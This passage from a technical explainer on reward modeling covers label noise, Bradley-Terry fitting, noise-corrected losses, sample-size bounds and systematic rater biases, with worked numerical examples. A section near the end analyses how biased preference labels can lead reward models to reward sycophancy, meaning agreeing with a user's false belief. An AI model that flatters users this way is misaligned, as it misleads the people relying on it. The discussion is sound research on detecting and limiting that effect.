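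They also tested their theorem on synthetic data with 16 items, using a small neural network to supply true scores between −1 and 1. One set of labels followed the Bradley-Terry formula. The other added cyclic preferences, which raised the first item's chance of beating the second, the second's chance of beating the third, and the third's chance of beating the first. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the learned scores fell from 0.24 to 0.10 on the first set and from 0.25 to 0.07 on the second. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the second.

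The learned scores thus approached the same target in both cases, even though the second set contained circular preferences, which no scores could express. Pukdee and colleagues designed these preferences to leave the target unchanged, whereas random flips change it, as the fall from 2 to 0.79 shows. The experiment therefore supports the theorem about the closest model but does not test how well scores withstand flipped labels.

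### When the order is enough

Shrunken gaps matter less if the policy depends only on the ranking. Sun and colleagues call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks any two responses in the same order as the true reward. Its scores are then an increasing function of the true reward. A developer who generates 16 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will keep the same answer under either reward.

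Sun and colleagues state the principle for this kind of selection by sampling and for contextual bandits, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It does not fully carry over to training that penalizes drift from the original model. In that setting, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Shrinking every reward gap to 60 percent of its size has the same effect as raising β by two thirds, so lowering β can undo it. But no single β can undo the distortion when large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones.

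The learned ranking can keep its order even when the flip rate varies between pairs. Sun and colleagues assume that the chance of a correct label is one half for equally good responses and rises with the reward gap. Most labels are then correct on every pair that has a better response, so the order is preserved. It would reverse only if labels on some kind of pair were wrong more than half the time.

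Flipped labels can also identify the better of two reward models. If a model's mistakes have nothing to do with the flips,

error rate on flipped labels = ε + (1 − 2ε) × error rate on unflipped labels

*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) gives this equation for decision trees, but it holds for any fixed set of predictions. At ε = 0.2, a model that matches 90 percent of the original labels matches 74 percent of the labels after random flipping, and a model that matches 80 percent of the originals matches 68 percent. The ranking stays the same, although the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6.

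Sun and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how often a model that predicts the noisy labels well will match the true order. The bound applies only if the model matches more than 85 percent of those labels. The score ceiling makes this impossible unless raters agree on at least 74.5 percent of pairs, so the bound does not apply at 70 percent agreement or to most of the human datasets in use. The case for those datasets rests on the simpler equation above.

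### How random flips can defeat a simple reward model

The equation implies that the model with the fewest errors on unflipped labels also has the fewest on flipped ones. But reward-model training minimizes the logistic loss, not the number of errors. This loss penalizes a confident mistake more than a narrow one, so a model with more errors can have the lower loss.

Philip Long and Rocco Servedio built their best-known result on this difference. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) restates the theorem, which covers any flip rate between zero and one half and a broad class of convex losses that includes the logistic loss. For each combination of flip rate and loss, there is a dataset of only three distinct points that some linear classifier labels without mistakes. But the linear classifier that minimizes the loss on labels flipped at that rate is wrong half the time,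 even with unlimited data.

The result applies directly to reward models whose score is a weighted sum of features. The reward gap between two responses is then the same weighted sum of their feature differences, so Bradley-Terry training is logistic regression on those differences. The example below uses the layout of points that Mansour and colleagues reproduce from the original proof, with ε = 0.2. Each row gives the better response's features minus the worse one's, and the last column gives the reward gap under the weights that minimize the logistic loss.

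| Share of pairs | Difference in feature 1 | Difference in feature 2 | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1 | 0 | 1.64 |
| One half | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| One quarter | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

In this example, careful raters always choose the better response, and 80 percent of the recorded labels on every pair favour it. A model that uses only feature 1 would order every pair correctly. If the labels were clean, training could give that feature a weight of 100, which would produce score gaps of at least 5 and a loss close to zero. The same weight would fit the noisy labels very badly, because each flipped label in the first row would add a loss of 100.

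The loss is lowest at weights of 1.64 on feature 1 and 2.60 on feature 2. Fitting the first row keeps the weight on feature 1 small, so that feature contributes a gap of only 0.08 to the other pairs, whose labels would fit best with a gap of 1.39. Raising the weight on feature 2 lowers the total loss because it moves the last row's gap much closer to 1.39 and the middle row's gap only slightly further away. But that slight move takes the middle row's gap below zero, which puts half of all pairs in the wrong order.

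The flip formula holds in this example, and most labels favour the right response on every pair. But a model with two weights cannot set three gaps separately, and the limit on log-odds changes which compromise has the lowest loss.

### Changing the loss

One remedy is a loss for which random flips don't change which model is best. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) introduces the "unhinged" loss, 1 − z, where z is the reward gap in favour of the chosen response. If each label flips with probability ε, the average loss is 1 − (1 − 2ε)z, where z is now the gap in favour of the response chosen before any flip. The flips only make the line less steep, so among models with weights of limited size, the same model has the lowest average loss with or without them. According to *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015), a linear loss is essentially the only convex loss with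 this property.

Long and Servedio reply that a loss can be immune to noise and still be inaccurate. They construct another three-point dataset on which minimizing the unhinged loss gives the wrong answer half the time, even when every label is clean. Widening a gap that is already correct lowers the loss as much as correcting one that is wrong by the same amount, so a few large differences can outweigh many small ones. They add that the unhinged loss has been reasonably accurate on natural data, so their example shows that this failure is possible but not that it is common.

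If the developer knows the flip rate, a correction can keep the logistic loss and remove the distortion. Natarajan and colleagues published it for ordinary classification in 2013, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. Chowdhury and colleagues apply it to reward models and to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. The corrected loss is

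[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose a careful label would favour A. The recorded label favours A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. When the two corrected losses are averaged with these weights, the terms for B cancel and the loss for A has the coefficient [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1. The corrected loss on noisy labels therefore equals, on average, the ordinary loss on clean labels. For a gap of 0.85 and ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is 0.07 when the recorded label favours A and 1.49 when it favours B. The weighted average is 0.36, the ordinary loss for a clean label.

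The corrected loss simplifies to the ordinary logistic loss minus zε/(1 − 2ε). It combines the logistic and unhinged losses, and the unhinged part grows with the flip rate. Because the corrected loss keeps falling below zero as z increases, it lies outside the class of losses in Long and Servedio's theorem. In the example above, a linear model trained on this loss with the right ε would order every pair correctly.

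Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the gold reward model. They flipped 40 percent of the labels, trained a reward model on them and then optimized a GPT-2 policy against it. The policy's average true reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss and 0.94 with the corrected one, compared with 0.99 with clean labels. Label smoothing, a more common adjustment, treats every label as only probably right. It adds the loss for the opposite label, whereas the correction subtracts it. Smoothing therefore further shrinks the reward gaps that the noise has already shrunk, but the policy still reached 0.87, so smaller gaps don't necessarily make a reward model worse for training a policy. With DPO, however, smoothing did worse than the ordinary loss.

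The experimenters knew the flip rate because they had set it. Correcting the loss with the wrong rate can do more harm than leaving it uncorrected. With a true gap of 2 and a true flip rate of 0.2, the ordinary loss settles at a gap of 0.99. A loss corrected for a flip rate of 0.1 settles at 1.30, and one corrected for 0.2 recovers the full 2. A loss corrected for 0.3 has no finite minimum, so the gap keeps growing as long as training continues. The same happens on any pair where the assumed flip rate exceeds the share of labels that favour the less popular response.

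Agreement rates do not determine ε, because slips and sincere disagreement lower agreement in the same way. At 70 percent agreement, ε could be anywhere from 0 to 0.184. Asking the same rater twice separates the two causes better. The 68 percent repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would imply ε = 0.20 if every change came from independent slips at a constant rate, but raters changed their answers more often on close pairs. For Anthropic's dialogue data, Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε and found that 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out labels.

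### Changing the model

Most developers apply no correction, so the usual answer to Long and Servedio is that reward models are not simple linear classifiers. Mansour and colleagues argue more generally that the failure depends on the type of classifier. They trained linear classifiers, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers on the three-point data, using the same losses and kind of training algorithm. The linear classifiers fell to chance once the small feature differences were small enough, while the trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers predicted as well as possible at every flip rate below one half. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* likewise concludes that for a sufficiently rich class of functions, the other losses lead to the same result as the linear loss.

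The success of the trees does not transfer directly to reward models. All the points in that dataset have the same correct label, so a tree can succeed by predicting that label everywhere, without using any features. A reward model cannot do this, because its prediction has to reverse when the two responses swap places. It can still succeed if it is flexible enough to score each response separately, because each of the three kinds of pair can then have a score gap of 1.39, which matches its labels exactly.

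But a flexible model still gives each response only one score. That restriction alone caused the mistake about A and D, where each response's score could already be set freely. The argument that rich model classes avoid the problem therefore holds for Long and Servedio's example, but it does not show that random flips are harmless in every set of comparisons.

Mansour and colleagues leave aside the danger that a flexible model will memorize flipped labels. Their classifiers train on every case that exists, with correct and flipped labels in the right proportions. A reward model usually has one label per pair, so if it can set every gap separately, it can also memorize every flipped label. It has to be flexible enough to avoid bad compromises between features, but restricted enough that labels on similar pairs offset one another's errors. The reward models of Wang, Zheng and colleagues still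 contradicted about a quarter of their labels, so they had not memorized them.

Even linear reward models do far better on real features than in the theorem's worst case. Pukdee and colleagues trained one on 10,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data, using fixed internal features of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its preferences matched those of a separate, stronger reward model on 74.0 percent of pairs from a different dataset, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is not a clean test of random flips, because the kinds of error in the training labels are unknown and the reference was itself a model. But it suggests that accuracy falls to chance only when features are arranged in a way that ordinary preference data seldom produce.

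## Theory of sample size: how many noisy comparisons are enough

If each label is right more than half the time, the majority on a pair always favours the better response given unlimited labels, but the worse response can win by chance when labels are limited. The number of labels needed to make this unlikely depends on whether labels on different pairs can be pooled.

### Repeated labels on one pair

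If each label on a pair is right 70 percent of the time and raters err independently, a majority vote of three raters is right 78.4 percent of the time and a majority vote of nine is right 90.1 percent of the time. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) give the general formula in *Get Another Label?*, which adds up the probabilities of all outcomes in which right labels outnumber wrong ones. Adding raters brings diminishing returns, especially when they are already good. At 90 percent accuracy, going from 3 raters to 11 adds little.

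Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives a simpler limit. If each of n labels is right with probability q, then

probability that the majority is wrong ≤ exp(−2n(q − ½)²)

At q = 0.7, this bound guarantees an error below 5 percent with 38 labels, although about 15 are enough in practice. At q = 0.51, the bound gives 15,000 labels, while the true requirement is nearly 7,000. The bound overestimates how many labels are needed, but it correctly describes how that number grows as q approaches one half. Halving the distance between q and one half quadruples the number of labels needed.

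Learning the size of the reward gap is a different task from learning its direction. A label's Fisher information measures how much it helps to estimate the size. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this information is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a rater prefers the first response. The standard error of a gap estimated from n labels is about 1/√(n × p(1 − p)). For a gap of 0.85, the information per label is 0.21, and 100 labels give a standard error of 0.22. For a gap of 4, it is 0.018, and 100 labels give a standard error of 0.75. A few labels are enough to show which response is better in such a pair, but raters almost always choose the same response, so the labels hardly distinguish a gap of 4 from a gap of 5.

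Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that estimating a pair's preference probability to within 10 percentage points takes between 28 and 97 labels when that probability is between 0.3 and 0.7. The number depends on the probability and on how much confidence the developer wants. They call the workload of labeling every pair that many times unacceptable.

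### Pooling labels through shared features

Reward models avoid this problem because a label on one pair also gives information about other pairs. Suppose a response's reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, such as whether it follows the instruction or gives an example. In every pair, exactly one response has each feature, so there are 524,288 ways to divide the features between the two responses. If the weights vary in size around 0.45, the reward gaps are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Raters who follow the Bradley-Terry formula then agree with each other on 70 percent of pairs, and a single label matches the majority preference on 78 percent.

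Each label now gives information about all 20 weights. The average of p(1 − p) over these pairs is 0.15, so with n labels on different pairs, each fitted gap has a variance of about 20/(0.15n). Putting all n labels on a single pair with p(1 − p) = 0.15 would give a variance of 1/(0.15n) for that pair but leave most other gaps unknown. So 2,000 labels, each on a different pair, determine the gap of any pair, even one no rater has seen, about as precisely as 100 labels on that pair alone would.

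| Labels, one per pair | Typical error in a reward gap | Pairs the model orders as the majority would |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.52 | 92% |
| 2,000 | 0.26 | 96% |
| 8,000 | 0.13 | 98% |

These figures are large-sample approximations. With 2,000 labels, the model has a population-level accuracy of 96 percent, even though 22 percent of its labels contradict the majority. Its remaining mistakes are mostly on close pairs. When the true gap is 0.2, a single rater picks the majority's choice 55 percent of the time and the model about 78 percent.

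The example assumes that the developer knows the right features and that raters err independently. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general version under similar assumptions. For a linear reward with d fixed features, the typical error in the gaps of the training pairs is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than a constant times

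√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n))

Here γ is the value of p(1 − p) at a large reward gap, which depends on how big the features and weights can be. The number of possible pairs does not appear in the formula. Doubling the number of features requires roughly twice as many labels, and halving the error requires four times as many.

Zhu and colleagues also cover rankings of several responses, such as those OpenAI collected for InstructGPT. They show that splitting each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did, still leads to the right weights. But n in their bound is then the number of rankings, so the 36 comparisons from one ranking of nine responses add only one to n. Fitting the whole ranking directly makes better use of large datasets.

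A reward model can have a small error on the training pairs and still lead to a poor choice among all responses. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with only four responses in which choosing the one with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, however many labels there are. This happens when the data rarely include some response. Its score stays uncertain, and a policy that maximizes the score will choose it whenever the error is upward. Subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each score fixes the problem in their example, and the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels.

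### What random flips cost

Random flips multiply the distance between each preference probability and one half by 1 − 2ε. Hoeffding's bound depends on the square of that distance, so the number of labels needed to identify the better response grows by a factor of

1/(1 − 2ε)²

This is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10 percent, 2.8 at 20 percent, 6.3 at 30 percent and 25 at 40 percent.

Fisher information gives the same factor for evenly matched pairs and a larger one for lopsided pairs. If p′ is the preference probability after flipping, the information that a label carries about the gap falls from p(1 − p) to

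(1 − 2ε)² × [p(1 − p)]² / [p′(1 − p′)]

When p is one half, p′ is also one half, and a noisy label carries exactly (1 − 2ε)² times as much information about the reward gap as a clean one. At a flip rate of 20 percent, measuring the gap then takes 2.8 times as many labels. At a gap of 2, the same flip rate requires 5.2 times as many, because flips obscure the rare choices of the worse response that reveal the size of the gap.

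Noisy labels still require more comparisons when the loss is corrected for a known flip rate. The correction of Natarajan and colleagues removes the distortion by dividing by 1 − 2ε, which magnifies the effect of every label, including the wrong ones. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, point out that the correction's weights become unstable as label accuracy approaches one half.

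Agreement rates give a rough estimate of the factor for human labels. If all pairs are equally hard and every departure from the majority counts as a flip, (1 − 2ε)² equals 2a − 1, where a is the rate at which two raters agree. Training then needs 1/(2a − 1) times as many labels, which is 2.5 times as many at 70 percent agreement and 3.8 times at 63 percent. By this measure, 25,000 labels from raters who agree 70 percent of the time are about as useful as 10,000 labels that always match the majority.

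The figure is similar for a mixture of pairs on which labelers are unanimous and pairs on which they choose at random. At 70 percent agreement, only 40 percent of the pairs in this mixture have a better response, so a developer needs 2.5 times as many pairs to include the same number of useful ones. The random labels also add noise, unless the model can tell from the features that the two responses are equally good.

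The factor of 3.8 assumes that the two groups behind the 63 percent figure, Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, are equally accurate. If the researchers always match the reference, the factor for the crowdworkers' labels is 15. All these factors somewhat understate how many more noisy labels than clean ones are needed, because a model can learn from perfectly clean labels faster than the bounds used to derive the factors imply.

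Even when random errors multiply the number of labels a developer has to buy by 15, they do not limit how accurate a well-specified reward model can become.

### Large gaps and well-connected comparisons

The number of labels is not the only thing that determines accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound that also depends on which responses raters compare. It assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the true scores are among those the model can represent. With high probability, for any positive number k,

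accuracy ≥ share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k − D × complexity/(k² × connectivity)

Accuracy here means the share of test pairs that the fitted model orders as the true scores do, and D is a constant.

The share of pairs with a gap of at least k matters because a model can misjudge a gap and still rank the two responses correctly. If the true gap is 2 and the model's estimate is off by less than 2, the better response still gets the higher score. When most pairs in a dataset differ clearly, the model can therefore make larger errors and still rank most of them correctly.

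The subtracted term bounds the share of pairs with an error of k or more, which by Markov's inequality is at most the mean squared error divided by k². The complexity term covers the remaining error from having a finite sample. It is larger for model classes flexible enough to fit random labels, and it shrinks as the number of labels grows. It also involves dividing by p(1 − p) at the largest possible gap, because labels on very lopsided pairs provide little information about the size of the gap.

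Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons determine the scores that matter in the test. For any two reward models the developer could have fitted, we can divide how much they disagree about the training pairs by how much their scores differ on the test responses. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. If two models agree on every training pair but rank test responses differently, connectivity is zero, and more labels of the same kind cannot show which model is right.

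When each response has its own score, connectivity depends only on which pairs are compared and how often. For four responses, comparing all six pairs equally often gives a connectivity of 2.67. Comparing only A with B, B with C and C with D gives 0.78, because the estimated gap between A and D is the sum of three estimates, each with its own error. For the same number of labels, the error bound is 3.4 times as large with these three pairs as with all six.

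The theorem is much more useful for identifying what improves accuracy than for predicting it. In the 20-feature example with 2,000 labels, the model's accuracy is about 96 percent, but the same argument guarantees only 59 percent, even using the actual mean squared error instead of an upper bound.

Pukdee and colleagues tested both factors on their 16-item synthetic data. To test the effect of gaps, they kept the order of the items but spaced their scores evenly, which makes the smallest gap as large as possible. A small neural network learned the order with far fewer comparisons when the scores were evenly spaced. The advantage was greatest on the closest pairs and shrank as the sample grew.

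To test connectivity, researchers kept the true scores fixed and varied how they drew the rejected responses. Connectivity was close to 4 when the draws were almost uniform, but fell to 0.03 when almost all the rejected responses were very poor and to 0.006 when almost all were very good. Accuracy was poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. In another test, they chose the rejected responses to maximize connectivity, which helped only when the reward gaps were already large.

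The linear reward model for Anthropic's dialogue data, which used features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was one of four. Each was trained on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, and all four were tested on pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instruction-following.

| Training data | Average reward gap | Connectivity to the test pairs (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogue data) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
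| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had smaller gaps than the two datasets that emphasize safety but much higher connectivity, and its model was more accurate. UltraFeedback had the largest gaps and the second-highest connectivity, and its model was the most accurate, though it had an advantage because the test pairs came from the same dataset. These results fit the theory, but HH-RLHF had nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and slightly larger gaps, without any gain in accuracy. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of gaps and connectivity from those of other differences between the datasets, including how noisy their labels are.

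The test labels came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, rather than from people, but the accuracies still show that 10,000 comparisons can train a fairly accurate reward model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct represents each response with 4,096 numbers, or features, so there were only about two and a half labels per feature, compared with 100 in the 2,000-label example. A much smaller number of directions among those features probably accounts for most differences in quality. Zhu and colleagues likewise expect the features of meaningful prompts and responses to occupy only a low-dimensional part of the space.

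### Guarantees for deep networks

Developers usually train the whole network instead of fitting weights to fixed features. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound for this case. They measure regret, the true reward lost by choosing the response with the highest fitted score instead of the best one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, and for a network of suitable size, regret shrinks at least as fast as

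N^(−β/((d + 2β)(3 − 2α)))

N is the number of comparisons, d is the number of inputs, and β measures how smoothly the true reward varies with them. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, describes how clear preferences are. When α is near 1, the best response has only a narrow majority over an alternative on very few prompts, but such prompts can be common when α is 0.

With 10 inputs and β = 2, the exponent is −1/21 at α = 0, so halving the bound on regret would take about two million times as much data. As α approaches 1, the exponent approaches −1/7 and the factor falls to 128. Language models have far more than 10 inputs, so the formula cannot explain why reward models learn from tens of thousands of comparisons. Their success must depend on structure that the theorem does not assume, such as useful features the language model learned before preference training. The theorem does show that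 clear preferences improve the rate of learning, not just the constant factor that random flips affect. Like the linear results, it requires a well-connected set of comparisons.

Luo and colleagues illustrate the effect of clarity in a simulation with 16,384 training comparisons. They replaced between 10 and 80 percent of the preference probabilities with values between 0.4 and 0.6, which made those labels nearly random, and tested the models on clean data. As the share of near-random labels grew, regret rose and varied more between runs. They suggest that developers may need to filter out ambiguous pairs. The simulation shows that making clear labels ambiguous does harm, but it does not test whether removing ambiguous pairs, without clear ones to replace them, would help.

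### One label on many pairs or several on a few

A developer with a fixed budget can buy one label on each of many pairs or several labels on each of a few. These options can be compared by their squared lead, which is the square of accuracy minus error rate. If two labelers agree 70 percent of the time and all pairs are equally difficult, a single label has a squared lead of 0.40. A majority vote of three labels is right 91 percent of the time and has a squared lead of 0.68. The vote is therefore worth 1.7 single labels but costs as much as three, so single labels are the better purchase if new pairs are free.

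If preparing a pair costs more than about twice as much as labelling it once, a vote of three gives more information for the same budget than single labels on more pairs. Preparing a pair of responses usually costs less than that, because a language model writes both in seconds and a rater has to read them. It could cost more if experts write the prompts for the purpose.

Voting also discards information, because a 2–1 split and a 3–0 split produce the same label even though they imply different gaps. Sheng and colleagues note this drawback and propose keeping conflicting labels as separate weighted examples. Bradley-Terry training can do this by including every label. In the 20-feature example, three labels on each of 667 pairs would be nearly as useful as one label on each of 2,000, since 667 varied pairs already cover all 20 features. A language model draws on far more features, so it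 gains more from new pairs.

Experiments on ordinary classification partly support this arithmetic. Sheng and colleagues trained decision trees on 12 datasets, flipping labels at chosen rates and testing on clean ones. Repeated labels gave a considerable advantage once each new example had a cost, and choosing which examples to relabel worked better than relabelling all of them. But repeated labels were sometimes better even when new examples were free, which the squared-lead calculation does not predict. The type of model is a likely reason, because a decision tree can keep splitting until it fits individual wrong labels, so it gains more from clean labels than a model that averages over many examples.

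Khetan and colleagues reach a more favourable result for single labels. Their method trains a model on the raw labels, estimates each worker's accuracy from how often the worker agrees with the model, and retrains with more weight on reliable workers. It needs only one label per example if each worker labels enough examples. They prove that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly when workers are accurate enough. Their experiments on image datasets, including one with real crowdsourced labels, support this when unlabelled examples cost nothing. They also cite 2014 work that found repeated labels help only when worker quality is below a threshold.

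The method assumes that a worker is equally accurate on every example of a given class, which describes preference labels poorly. If applied to them, it could also mistake a rater with unusual but sincere tastes for an unreliable one.

Lin and colleagues studied preference data, but instead of testing repeated labels they looked for an alternative. They trained an initial reward model on Anthropic's dialogue data and removed the pairs with the smallest predicted reward gaps. As a check, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. Its judgements matched the human labels on 83 percent of pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps and on fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest. They report that reward models trained on the filtered data led to policies that GPT-4 judged to be better.

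Their theoretical argument for filtering is weaker than this result. They compare the loss from a single label with the loss averaged over many raters and count the difference as a bias, but this assumes that the recorded label always favours the majority's choice. If labels are random draws, some favour the other response, and the differences cancel across pairs with similar features. A model then learns less from close pairs than from clear ones, but the close pairs do not bias it. Gooding and Mansoor's best reward model also learned from pairs with varying levels of rater agreement, not just the clearest ones.

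For training data, the theory favours labelling many varied pairs once each, unless pairs are expensive or label accuracy is close to one half. The experimental support is indirect because it comes mainly from image and tabular classification. Repeated labels are more useful in test sets, because later comparisons can't offset a wrong label there. If single labels are 70 percent accurate, testing against the majority vote of nine independent raters raises a perfect model's expected score from 70 to 90 percent.

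## Theory of systematic errors: when more labels do not help

The sample sizes above assume that labels on each pair favour the better response more often than not, and that raters err independently. If labels tend to favour the worse response, collecting more of them only makes the wrong ranking more certain. If raters tend to make the same errors, extra labels add much less information than the same number of independent labels would.

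### A bias that raters share

Suppose that raters like long answers regardless of quality. Let r(y) be the true reward of a response y, and b(y) the extra appeal it gets from its length. A rater then chooses A over B with probability

σ([r(A) + b(A)] − [r(B) + b(B)]) = σ(Δr + Δb)

where Δr and Δb are the differences in true reward and in appeal. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with r + b in place of r. Given unlimited labels on well-connected comparisons, a flexible enough reward model can match every preference probability exactly, and the scores that do so are r + b, up to a constant. The loss is then at its minimum, so nothing in training pushes the model from r + b towards r.

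If a long response is worse than a short one by 0.5 but gains 1.0 from a bias toward length, it leads by 0.5 overall and wins 62 percent of the labels. The majority of 9 labels favours it 78 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 labels does so more than 99 percent of the time. Without the bias, the short response would have won 62 percent of the labels. Two raters agree on this pair 53 percent of the time with or without the bias, so their agreement rate does not reveal it.

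A bias of this size reverses the order of a pair only when the longer response is worse by less than 1.0. If the longer response is better, the bias just increases its lead.

Opposite biases largely cancel. If half the raters add 1.0 for length and the other half subtract 1.0, a response that is better by 0.5 wins 60 percent of the labels whether it is longer or shorter. The fitted gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.40, but the better response still scores higher. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a related result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. The learned scores rank responses by their average value across raters if raters' deviations from that average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, and a mild further condition holds.

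Even a few biased labels can matter when their biases don't cancel. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers raters who work under prolonged strain and come to favour emotionally validating answers. In one of its illustrations, a fifth of the labels come from such raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response. This raises the share of all labels favouring that response by 3 percentage points, which creates a reward gap of 0.12 on an evenly matched pair.

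A bias of three points is about as large as the sampling error of 280 labels. With 28,000 labels, the sampling error falls to 0.3 points, but the bias is still 3. The strained raters don't have to influence one another for this to happen, because a shift in their average remains even when every rater errs independently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the effect of strain as a hypothesis. Most of the public evidence on strain comes from content moderation, and nobody has shown that it changed the preference labels behind any particular model.

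A bias can also depend on the prompt. Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied belief even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on unlimited labels rewards it. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they pair each response that agrees with the user with each one that corrects the user, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing responses get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds is positive.

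The kind of response that wins most pairs can still get the lower average reward. If raters favour agreement by 60 to 40 on 90% of such pairs but favour correction by 99 to 1 on the rest, the average log-odds of preferring agreement are −0.09, so the learned reward favours correction on average. When the preferences do not fit the formula, the average log-odds still predict which kind of response gets the higher reward, provided they are large compared with the model's fitting error.

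Shapira and colleagues also used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Biased labels could explain this, but so could the reward models' failure to distinguish true answers from false ones.

### Flip rates that depend on the content

The proof that random flips preserve each pair's majority used one flip rate for all pairs. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) lets the flip rate vary from item to item. It studies ordinary two-class problems; for preference labels, the item is a pair of responses and the class is which of the two is better.

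Their condition for classification is that the flip rate stays below one half on every item and does not depend on the item's true label. With a flexible enough model and unlimited data, the best classifier for the noisy labels is then also the best for the clean ones. They also bound the cost of stopping short of that ideal. If ε_max is the highest flip rate on any item, a classifier's excess error on clean labels is at most

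excess error on noisy labels / (1 − 2ε_max)

The bound's denominator depends on the highest flip rate, not the average. When that rate is 45 percent, the bound on error on clean labels is ten times the excess error on noisy labels.

An average flip rate is therefore a poor measure of the damage. Suppose careful raters would all agree on every pair, and two datasets each have an average flip rate of 20 percent. In the first, every pair has that rate. In the second, the rate is 10 percent on four fifths of the pairs and 60 percent on the remaining fifth, perhaps because those pairs set a fluent wrong proof against a clumsy correct one. The last two rows of the table describe a model that has learned the majority label on every pair.

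| | 20% on every pair | 10% on most pairs, 60% on a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 68% | 76% |
| Model matches new labels | 80% | 84% |
| Model picks the better response | 100% | 80% |

The second dataset scores better on both measures a developer can calculate from labels, but its model gets a fifth of the pairs wrong. A perfect model would match only 80 percent of that dataset's labels, so a developer who compared the two models by held-out accuracy would choose the wrong one.

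Even flip rates below one half can reverse the majority preference if they depend on which response the rater prefers. Suppose raters who prefer the longer response record the wrong choice 10 percent of the time, and raters who prefer the shorter one do so 30 percent of the time. If 40 percent of raters prefer the longer response, it receives 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60, or 54 percent of the labels. The same reversal happens on every pair where between a third and a half of raters prefer the longer response, while pairs with a clearer preference keep their order.

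Ranking requires stricter conditions on the noise than classification does. Menon and colleagues show that noisy labels still give the correct ranking of items by class probability if flips are most common on evenly split items and become rarer as opinion becomes more one-sided. (If the two classes have different flip rates, there is also a limit on how the difference may vary.) Gap-dependent error fits this pattern.

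When flips are concentrated on the clear pairs instead, a reward model can misrank responses even though the majority preference in every pair is unchanged. Suppose careful raters prefer A to C 90 percent of the time and B to C 70 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A then scores 1.35 higher than B. If A is hard to follow and 40 percent of the labels comparing it with C flip, only 58 percent of them favor A. If 5 percent of the labels comparing B with C flip, 68 percent favor B. A reward model trained only on these two comparisons scores A 0.32 above C and B 0.75 above C, so it ranks B above A.

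Label errors may do little harm when they fall mostly near the boundary between two classes. Menon and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten sixes from sevens after flipping 30 percent of the training labels, mostly on images near that boundary. A standard linear classifier was right on 94.5 percent of clean test images, and an algorithm that also learns how label probability changes with the score reached 95.7 percent. The task was easier than most because the researchers had removed the images that a straight boundary could not separate. Still, both classifiers did better with 30 percent of labels flipped than the model in the table did with 20 percent.

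### Raters who want different things

Labels can also lead to an unexpected ranking even when no rater makes a mistake. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A, and each rater labels every pair according to that ranking. Most raters prefer A to both B and C. But if each pair appears equally often, Bradley-Terry training still gives B the highest score, about 0.3 above A's.

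| Pair | Raters who prefer the first response | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 42% |
| A and C | 60% | 78% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

B comes first because it wins 70 percent of its comparisons in total, while A wins 60 percent and C wins 20 percent.

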